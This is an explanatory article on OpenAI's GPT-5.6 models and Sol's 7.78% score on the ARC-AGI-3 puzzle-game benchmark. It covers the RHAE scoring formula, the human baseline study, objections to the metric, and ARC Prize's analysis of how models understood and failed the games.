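# GPT-5.6 and its score on ARC-AGI-3

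## The release of GPT-5.6 and its 7.8% score

GPT-5.6 is a family of three large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released them on 9 July 2026. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a score of 7.78% the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

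ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets testers compare models. The ARC Prize foundation makes it and runs the official tests. Each task is a game on a grid, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline, and a model that matched the baseline throughout would score 100%. Sol did badly by that measure, but better than any other frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that ARC Prize had tested until then. Newer models have since scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September.

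### The three models

OpenAI announced the models on 26 June 2026, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but at first gave only a small group of partners access. The US government had asked for this limit after OpenAI told it what the models could do. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term rule, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. The preview lasted thirteen days, until OpenAI released the models generally with a second announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

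The number in the name is the generation, and Sol, Terra and Luna are capability levels that OpenAI plans to update separately. Sol is the flagship. Terra cost half as much at launch and, according to OpenAI, performs about as well as the company's previous model, GPT-5.5. Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Most paying ChatGPT subscribers could use Sol from the start, while people on the free plan got Terra in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers could use all three models through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back without a chat window. Outside testers usually use the API too.

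OpenAI charges API users for the tokens they send (input) and the tokens the model writes (output). A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Before it answers, a model such as Sol writes private reasoning, in which it breaks the problem down and tries different approaches. This reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Users cannot read these tokens through the API but pay for them at the output price.

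| Model | Launch price, 9 July 2026 | Reduced price | Reduced from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 input, $30 output | $4 input, $20 output | 21 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 input, $15 output | $2 input, $12 output | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 input, $6 output | $0.20 input, $1.20 output | 30 July 2026 |

These are prices per million tokens. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to Terra and Luna to lower running costs. Sol's lower price is a promotion. It began on 21 August, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and OpenAI promised to keep it through at least 21 November.

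### Effort, context and harness

Users can set the model's reasoning effort, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, defines as the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem. More effort usually produces better answers but takes longer and costs more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's reference page, lists six levels: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. OpenAI introduced max with GPT-5.6 to give the model more time than xhigh does to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach.

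Another setting, ultra, runs several agents in parallel on one task, four by default. An agent here is a model that acts in a series of steps and responds to the result of each one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, ultra raised Sol's score from 90.4% to 92.2%. OpenAI published no ultra result for ARC-AGI-3.

The tier and effort level together determine what a user gets for the money. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran its own set of tasks with each model at max effort. An average task cost $0.55 with Terra and $0.21 with Luna, roughly 50% and 80% less than with Sol. In the firm's results, for every effort level of Terra, some level of Luna or Sol was either better at no extra cost or just as good for less, which left little reason to choose Terra.

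A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and its own private reasoning. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for all three GPT-5.6 models, enough for several long novels. Long games can take up a lot of space because the model has to read a new picture of the grid after every move.

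A language model on its own only produces text, so to play a game it needs a harness, the software that describes the game's current state to the model, passes the model's move to the game and reports what happened. The harness also decides how much of the earlier play stays in the context window. The same model can therefore get different scores in different harnesses, as Sol did. On 29 July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, as its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning.

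### The earlier ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test and later co-founded ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of few-shot generalization on novel tasks, meaning that the test-taker sees a few examples of something new and has to work out the rule behind them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each example is a pair of small coloured grids showing a grid before and after a transformation, and the test-taker must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The tasks are designed so that outside knowledge helps little, because Chollet wants to measure what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, rather than the facts and skills a person or model has already built up.

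Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew larger and were trained on more text. That changed with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 then made the tasks more complex. The best of the 1,455 teams in ARC Prize's 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% on the private tasks, though entrants were limited to only $50 of computing for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

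By July 2026, frontier models had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on the first and 92.5% on the second. The entry covers the whole GPT-5.6 family, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is Sol's, so these two scores are presumably Sol's as well. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

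A grid puzzle gives the model all the evidence at the start, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game the model has to act to get any evidence, then remember what it found and use it. The scoring also differs. On the first two tests the percentage reflects tasks solved, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it also depends on how many moves the model used. The 92.5% and 7.78% scores are therefore not on the same scale, and 7.78% is not the share of games that Sol won.

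### The scores at launch

OpenAI put the ARC-AGI-3 results near the end of its launch announcement, under the heading of abstract reasoning. They covered six models, here in order of score:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.42% |
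| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.18% |

According to a footnote, Claude Opus 4.8's score is from a run at high effort, not max, because no other ARC-AGI-3 result for it had appeared. (The marker in the table points to the preceding note, which concerns a medical test.) Sol ran at max effort, and the essayist Alberto Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put the cost of that run at close to $20,000. The comparison therefore favours Sol somewhat, since Opus 4.8 might have scored higher with more time to reason, though it would have needed about five times its score to catch up.

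ARC Prize's table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time and Sol's closest rival on many other benchmarks. Sol therefore set a record only among the models that ARC Prize had tested.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 drew the attention: Sol's 7.78% was about 18 times the 0.43% scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* records that GPT-5.5's score comes from the semi-private set. The foundation withholds these games from the public and uses them for its verified scores, so it is unlikely that a developer could have prepared a model specifically for them.

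Still, the eighteenfold ratio is so high largely because GPT-5.5's score was very low. In percentage points, Sol gained 7.35 over GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, it gained 25.6 points, from 47.9% to 73.5%. That is a larger gain on a scale of the same length, although Sol's score was only about 1.5 times GPT-5.5's. The ARC-AGI-3 scores do show that GPT-5.5 could hardly play the games at all and that Sol had at least begun to.

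The three GPT-5.6 models scored much closer together on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark in the announcement, which tests long professional tasks across 55 fields. Sol led with 52.7% in OpenAI's table, followed by Terra at 50.4% and Luna at 50.3%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored almost ten times as high as Terra and over forty times as high as Luna. Luna also fell below GPT-5.5, which it had beaten on Agents' Last Exam. The order of models that all score under 1% doesn't mean much, but the gap between Sol and the two smaller models is too wide to dismiss. The smaller models had very little of the ability the games require, and their results on professional tasks gave no sign of this.

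OpenAI's models trailed on SWE-Bench Pro, in which models have to fix problems in real software projects. Sol scored 64.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, Claude Fable 5 80% and Claude Mythos 5 80.3%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed the deficit at launch and suggested that it might explain why OpenAI had published an article about the benchmark the day before. Although Opus 4.8 beat Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, it scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at repairing software evidently did not carry over to the games in any simple way.

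Sol also scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 seems surprisingly low by comparison, since ordinary people can learn the games by playing them. Not everyone reaches 100%, but OpenAI later estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, far above Sol.

The 7.8% score was the best that any tested frontier model had achieved, but it was a small fraction of the human baseline. Romero called it "scandalously bad and scandalously good". OpenAI wrote that the low scores had initially left it "puzzled", and asked whether two-dimensional puzzle games were unusually hard for its models or whether something else explained the scores.

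## How ARC-AGI-3 games are played and scored

An ARC-AGI-3 game opens with a list of permitted actions and a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the frame as a picture on a screen, while programs receive it as a number from 0 to 15 for each cell. In ARC Prize's tests, language models read the frame as text.

On each turn, the player chooses one action and gets the next frame, or a short sequence of frames if something moves across the grid. The game doesn't change between turns, so the player can think for as long as it likes. ARC Prize explains in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that it wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

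All games draw on a common set of actions, described in ARC Prize's developer documentation. Four usually stand for up, down, left and right. A fifth varies by game and might, for example, rotate or select something. Some games also let the player click on a cell or undo the last move. Each frame lists the actions the game accepts, but if clicking is allowed, the player must find out which of the 4,096 cells respond.

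The agent gets no information about what the objects on the grid represent, what its inputs do to them or what completes a level, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). The prompt in ARC Prize's official tests begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt covers how the model should reply and what carries over to the next turn.

Each game has at least six levels. Winning one level starts the next, and completing the last level wins the game. A player can also lose. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* describes an early version of ls20, one of the public games, in which the player has to reach a target before running out of energy. After a loss, the only valid action is a reset. A reset restarts the current level, leaves completed levels as they are and counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification,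 and Verification* (2026). Reasoning between moves carries no penalty, however long it takes.

### One game from the first move

The public game cd82 shows how much a player has to work out. (The games have four-character codes because real names could give away the goal.) The first frame of cd82 includes a container and a pattern at the top left. The player has no particular reason to think the pattern matters.

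The obvious way to start is to try the buttons. In a run that ARC Prize analysed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that the third button, which often means "left" in other games, rotates the container. By its sixth action, it had seen the fifth button apply paint, but it had not yet worked out a rule for playing the game.

To work out the rule, the player has to connect these effects with the pattern in the corner. The pattern is the target, and the container's direction determines which side gets the paint, so the player copies the target by turning the container the right way and then applying the paint. Opus 4.7 never made this connection and scored 0% on the game. Eight of the 11 people who tried it completed all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Two of the others could not get past level 2, but most players who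 got past it finished the game, so the main difficulty seems to be understanding the game at the start.

ARC Prize says its games test four abilities, and a player needs all of them in cd82. Exploration means trying the buttons to get information that the first frame does not contain. Modelling means using the results to work out a rule for predicting what the next action will do. Goal-setting means deciding, without being told, to copy the pattern. Planning and execution mean choosing the order of turns and dips, carrying them out, and correcting any that go wrong.

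Later levels add to what the player has learned. In ar25, level 1 involves mirrored movement, and in level 2 the player can also move the axis of the mirror. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and ARC Prize accepts that a player may occasionally win it by luck. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, although ARC Prize's general limit for random play is one win in 10,000.

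### What the games assume, and who can see them

The games are supposed to require only core knowledge, a psychologists' term for the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have from early childhood. ARC Prize lists four kinds:

- objects persist, move and collide
- shapes have symmetries, rotations, insides and outsides
- things fall, bounce and keep moving
- some objects act with intentions and pursue goals

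The games may not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games or to one another's work. As a check, they asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

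These restrictions keep out most learned knowledge, but probably not all of it. For example, anyone who has played video games will be familiar with the idea of a limited energy supply, which ls20 uses.

ARC Prize divided its 135 games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration, open to everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Verified scores for models that ARC Prize reaches through an API |
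| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

The public games are deliberately easier than the others, for both people and AI. The two private sets also use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games, so practising on the public games should help less. Sol scored 13.3% on the public set with the Standard harness, compared with 7.78% on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human players' moves. The semi-private set is safer but carries a small risk of leaks, since the games pass through the servers of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests.

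### The RHAE score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It starts with the individual level. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took to complete it, then

> level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

An agent that completes a level in the baseline number of actions scores 100%. If it takes twice as many actions it scores 25%, and if it takes three times as many it scores about 11%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to a cap of 115%, which keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

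The equation printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* report differs from this one in applying the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the report's text gives the maximum as 115%, and so does *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. The two equations give different scores only on levels where an agent beats the baseline by a clear margin.

The next step combines the levels into a score for the game. Each level counts in proportion to its number, so level 6 has six times the weight of level 1. Let *W* be the sum of all the level numbers in the game, and *C* the sum for the levels that the agent completed. *P* is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its score. Then

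> game score = min(*C*, *P*) / *W*

In a six-level game, *W* is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the game, or 4.8%, and the last is worth 28.6%. *C* caps the score, so an agent that completes every level except the last cannot get more than 15/21, or 71.4%, even if it beats the baseline on each of the first five. *Witness* (2026), which uses RHAE for a different set of puzzles, explains that playing one level very efficiently can make up for playing another inefficiently, but never for leaving one unsolved.

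The total score is the plain average of the game scores.

In its official tests, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because long runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible. That is true for the level itself, where an agent at five times the baseline would earn only 4%, but the agent also loses the chance to reach later levels, which are worth more.

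### The rule that applied in July

The scoring changed in the months before Sol's test. According to ARC Prize (2026), the squaring and the level weights date from 9 March 2026. When the benchmark launched that month, no level could score more than 100%. The baseline was then the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

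On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline changed partly because a lucky guess by the second-best player could set the standard for everyone else. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would finish below 100% even after easily beating it on all the others.

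ARC Prize said the combined effect was about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Its change logs list no later revision of the formula, so the April version applied to the 7.78% score.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays a six-level game with the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Level number × score |
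|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 200, unfinished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

On level 1 the squared ratio is 156%, which the cap reduces to 115%. On level 4 the agent reaches the limit of five times the baseline, which ends its game. *P* is 3.18 and *C* is 6, so the game score is 3.18/21, or 15.1%. The agent completes half the levels and beats the human baseline on one of them. If it had matched the baseline on all three completed levels, it would have scored 28.6%.

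The same total can come from very different play. Here are three invented agents on a set of 55 games, again with six levels each:

| What the agent does | Games won | Levels completed | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the baseline throughout four games and on the first three levels of a fifth, and fails every other level | 4 | 27 of 330 | 7.8% |
| In every game, matches the baseline on level 1, takes 23 actions on level 2 against a baseline of 13, and fails level 3 | 0 | 110 of 330 | 7.8% |
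| Completes every level of every game with 3.58 times the baseline number of actions | 55 | 330 of 330 | 7.8% |

An agent that scores 7.8% could therefore have won none of the games or all of them. Only the recordings of Sol's games show what it did.

The gap between levels completed and score also appears in high-scoring runs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which the agent SARBLOH cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, but scored 59.4%. It lost most of its points on levels it did not complete, and missing a level late in a game loses more points than missing an early one. On the levels it cleared, SARBLOH typically used about a quarter fewer actions than the baseline.

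### The human study

The baselines come from paid volunteers whom ARC Prize tested in person in San Francisco. The technical report reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it as about 500.

The participants were members of the public with varied jobs, ages and levels of education. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles or mention AI to them. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants played about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded a small number of sessions in which people rushed through the games with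 little effort.

About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. It sent the other games back to their developers.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If there are two middle values, it takes the higher one. People who gave up before completing the level are not counted. Excluding them matters most for the last levels of hard games. Only two of 14 players finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80, so in each game the finisher who used more actions would set the baseline for the final level.

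### How well people score

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people could finish each game, because ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that fewer than two could finish. A typical person does not solve every game. Players completed the whole game in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts at public games that ARC Prize released. All ten players finished r11l, but in most games about half the players did not finish, and in some nearly everyone failed.

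OpenAI estimates that the average tester would get an RHAE score of 48% if ARC Prize scored people the way it scores models. This is a different measure from the completion figures, but it fits them well. A player who fails a game still gets credit for the levels completed, and a player who finishes may lose points for using more actions than the baseline.

The released attempts rule out an average human score above 90% on the public games. Even if every player who failed a game had completed all but its last level, and nobody had lost points for inefficiency, the average over the 342 attempts would be only about 86%. An individual can score above 90%, but only by finishing nearly every level, and someone who finishes them all can use only about 5% more actions than the baseline. A human score above 90% therefore reflects a strong player or an easy selection of games, rather than the average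 tester.

OpenAI reported the average person's score of 48% alongside results on the public games, so comparing it with Sol's 7.78%, which comes from harder games, is a little misleading. Sol's 13.3% on the public games is a closer comparison, and the average person scored between three and four times that.

### Objections to the metric

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that frontier AI scored below 1%. These percentages are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an RHAE score. momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked its measurements to get the result it wanted. momom2 argued that the metric guarantees high scores for people and penalizes any performance below theirs.

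The criticism of the headline is fair, because on a common scale the average person would score about 48%, not 100%. But that figure also weakens the rest of the complaint, since a metric that guaranteed high human scores would not give the average tester less than 50%. Even 48% was far above what any frontier model could score in March.

momom2 also argued that the score comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best human. That is too strong, at least under the April rule. The standard is now the median finisher, and an agent that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69% for the level. The squaring is severe all the same. ARC Prize defends it on the ground that a simple ratio would give half marks to an agent that took twice as many actions as a person, and so would not separate good play from mediocre play clearly enough. It also wanted to discourage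 agents from trying everything until something works. The general idea of combining success with efficiency comes from robotics, where a similar measure takes account of the length of a robot's path as well as whether it arrives.

OpenAI also objects to the scoring because, as it points out, models are not told how ARC Prize will score them and never see their score. A model that explores carefully before committing itself is therefore penalized under a rule it doesn't know about. ARC Prize answers that people and models got the same information. The people also had no financial reason to save moves, since their bonus was for finishing a game. Some restarted levels to find a more efficient solution, so they may have guessed that efficiency mattered, but overall the pay scheme probably made the baseline easier to match.

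ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, although users pay for computing time. ARC Prize argues that cost shows how much computation a model used, whereas the number of actions shows how much experience it needed to learn the game. Outside a game, a wasted action can also do damage. However, two players can use the same number of actions and have quite different ideas of what they are doing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparisons with human efficiency reveal differences that a simple pass rate hides, but warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

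One argument for the metric has also weakened. ARC Prize expected AI to eventually solve the games but need far more actions than people. It has since found that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, and GPT-6 later beat the human baseline on most levels. If that pattern holds generally, the score mostly reflects which levels a model can complete, and counting actions adds less information than ARC Prize had hoped.

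People look at a picture while models read thousands of numbers, which may make the games harder for models in a way that has little to do with reasoning. ARC Prize replies that models can cope with the format. It points out that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, tr87, when researchers at Duke University gave it a specially designed harness but kept the frames in the same format. On another game, bp35, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. The tr87 result shows that the format did not make that game impossible, but the format could still be a serious handicap in other games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, decides results on ARC-AGI-3.

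## What GPT-5.6 Sol got right and wrong in the games

ARC Prize records the moves in its official runs and whatever the model writes about its choices. ARC Prize says Sol's recordings show that it usually understood how a game worked but failed to plan its way through it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that perception decides the results. Earlier models tended to get stuck sooner, because they noticed what a button did but didn't work out the rules of the game.

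### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

Before Sol came out, ARC Prize analyzed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games, or about three runs per game for each model if the replays were split evenly. The staff first wrote down a correct strategy for each game. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code then compared the models' written reasoning with that strategy and looked for patterns across games, and a person checked the findings.

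The most common failure was to see a local effect and draw the wrong general rule from it, or none at all. In cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 failed to connect the buttons with the target pattern. The model came closer in cn04, where by action 23 it had found the right method, which was to rotate a shape and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal, and by action 60 it wrongly saw progress in the top row of the grid. It scored 0% on the game.

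Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. In their reasoning, they mentioned games such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It also scored 0% on ls20. In cd82, the same model thought of falling sand and of Flood-It, a game about spreading one colour across a board. ARC Prize accepts that remembering other games can help in principle, but the models built a whole theory on a slight visual resemblance and then used their actions to test it.

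Sometimes a model won a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the character it was controlling. Level 1 could be won despite that mistake, but level 2 required matching shapes and pushing. By then Opus had turned its theory into a rule that it should click each target to fill it. It stuck to this rule and never recovered, scoring 2.04% for the game.

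In ar25, Opus identified the mirrored movement of level 1 by its fourth action. In level 2, at action 227, it discovered that it could move the mirror's axis, but then it invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. It scored 0.15%. Level 1 is worth up to 4.8% of a six-level game and somewhat less of a longer one, so Opus must have taken several times the baseline number of actions to complete it, despite recognising the mechanic so early.

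ARC Prize describes the two models' different weaknesses in terms of compression, the ability to reduce many observations to a short rule. Opus settled on a rule quickly and acted on it with confidence, even when the rule was wrong. GPT-5.5 had more ideas, including some of the right ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, it named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never built a plan around them. Their scores on the semi-private games, 0.18% for Opus and 0.43% for GPT-5.5, don't reflect how differently they played.

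### What Sol did better

Sol improved most at the start of a game. Alberto Romero, whose essay quotes parts of ARC Prize's July analysis, reports that the foundation attributes the higher score to Sol because it "correctly orients itself in a new environment first", not because it executes better. Romero says Sol almost always figures out a game's core mechanics, and when it loses, it loses later, in planning or execution, and never in perception. "Never" is probably too strong if Sol only "almost always" understands the mechanics, but the contrast with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is clear enough.

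The example comes from the game LP85, where coloured tiles sit on horizontal tracks and a vertical loop that crosses them. Sol was trying to move an upper tile with the loop, but that would also have disturbed a lower tile. It identified that the horizontal tracks move independently and wrote: "Park the lower color-11 tile one step right". With the lower tile out of the way, the loop could move the upper tile alone. Sol then clicked the cell that would carry out the first step.

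The plan is like shunting a railway wagon into a siding to let another pass. It is not hard for a person, but it requires combining the fact that the loop would disturb the lower tile with the fact that the horizontal track can take that tile elsewhere. It also requires a move with no immediate benefit.

Romero says Sol was also the first verified frontier model to beat a whole game, but he doesn't name the game. It can't have been cd82, because OpenAI noted on 29 July that no frontier model on the leaderboard for that game had solved any level beyond the first. It could have been LP85, but we can't tell from one good move whether Sol finished that game.

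A single win accounts for little of the 7.78%. The semi-private set has 55 games, so a perfect game adds 1.8 percentage points, and Sol's total equals about 4.3 perfect games. If Sol won only one semi-private game, with a perfect score, its remaining credit would average about 6% across the other 54. In a six-level game, an agent would score about 6% by matching the human baseline on level 1 and completing level 2 rather inefficiently. If the game Sol beat was a public one, the whole 7.78% may have come from games it didn't finish. Sol's actual scores surely varied more between games, but the arithmetic fits a model that makes early progress in many games and finishes very few.

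Claude Opus 5, which soon took the record from Sol, solved five games that no model had solved before, as The Decoder reported.

### Where its plans broke down

ARC Prize attributed the failure to "Sol's reasoning on top". When a game required a longer chain of inference, Sol could no longer combine what it had learned into a working plan.

LP85 gives an idea of what a longer chain involves. Parking one tile to let another pass takes a single insight. If a level had several tiles and more than one loop, the player would also have to decide which tile to move first, where to park the others and when to bring each one back. Each decision would limit the next, and a mistake in the order might only show up many moves later, so a player who knew exactly what every control does could still get lost.

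The scoring penalizes this kind of weakness heavily, because later levels count for more. An agent that matched the baseline on the first two levels of every six-level game, and then failed level 3, would score 14.3%. That agent would have to understand the basic mechanics of every game, and its score would be nearly twice Sol's. Sol's low score is therefore consistent with ARC Prize's view that Sol usually knew what was going on.

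That view is harder to reconcile with what ARC Prize concluded after testing GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model: frontier models that understand a game generally play it about as efficiently as people. Sol finished few games, which is surprising if it almost always understood the mechanics. One possible explanation is that it understood parts of a game, such as which button turns the container or that a track moves on its own, but not what a whole level required. Another is that efficiency figures cover only the levels a model completes. They leave out levels where a model knew the mechanics but still failed, and Sol lost most of its points on those levels.

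ARC Prize later credited Opus 5's leading score of 30.16% to stronger logical reasoning, which it thought Sol had lacked.

### The cost of the run and the effect of reasoning effort

Sol's full run at max effort cost close to $20,000, according to Romero. If that covered only the 55 semi-private games, each game cost about $360. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

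The high price probably has a lot to do with how Sol played. OpenAI looked at some of Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time reasoning about each action and made little progress. That reasoning adds to the cost.

ARC Prize's results table has one ARC-AGI-3 score for Sol, with no breakdown by game, level or reasoning effort. The closest available comparison is GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize ran at six effort levels with its Standard harness. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at max. Based on those scores, Sol would probably have done worse with less effort, although Astra's score didn't always rise with effort. It scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, twice its score at low.

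Astra's run cost less at max effort (about $26,100) than with no reasoning (about $49,800). This is probably because a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer moves, and the model has to reread the game's history at each move, which costs money. A lower effort setting might therefore not have saved ARC Prize any money on Sol.

### How strong the evidence is

Sol was scored on only 55 games and failed most of them. Each game was worth up to 1.8 points, so a couple of lucky or unlucky games could have changed its score noticeably, and ARC Prize's table gives no margin of error. Luck alone probably doesn't explain Sol's record, though. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, was worth about three and a half perfect games, and no verified frontier model had ever completed one.

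There is less evidence for the account of how Sol played. ARC Prize's *Task lp85* lists LP85 as a public game, so the parking move there didn't count toward the 7.78% score, which came from harder, secret games. Sol may have identified the mechanics less reliably in those games, and outsiders can't check.

GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in ARC Prize's default tests, so ARC Prize did separate runs in an "analysis mode" that prompted the model to describe how it interpreted the game and what it planned to try next. These runs didn't count towards the official score. A model may play differently when it has to explain itself, so the mistakes ARC Prize found in analysis mode may not be quite the ones that produced GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%.

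Sol's remark about parking the tile ends with the command for a click, so it looks like a short note sent with the move rather than part of the longer reasoning before it. Such notes can be misleading. GPT-5.5 wrote down the right idea about the mirror in ar25 but didn't use it, and Opus 4.7 won a level of ka59 with the wrong idea. The LP85 note is better evidence than most because the click that followed was part of the plan it described. Notes are less useful for explaining a defeat, because a few lines of text rarely show whether a long plan failed because it was bad from the start or because Sol lost track of a good one.

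Sol could lose track of a plan because the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Suppose Sol has just parked the tile in LP85. On its next turn, it sees a tile out of place, but it can read why in its note and carry on. If it had also worked out the next eight moves without writing them down, it has to reconstruct them from the current picture, and it might well arrive at a different plan each time. This has more chances to happen in a longer plan.

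A player with a poor memory would therefore do worse as the chain of inference got longer, and so would a player who plans poorly. ARC Prize's description of Sol's failures fits either explanation.

Sol's results on the game cd82 suggest that memory mattered a lot. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol got no further than level 1, like every other frontier model. When OpenAI used a harness that kept Sol's reasoning, the same model solved all six levels, so it must have been capable of the planning that cd82 requires. However, OpenAI chose this game to open its article, so it is probably not a typical case.

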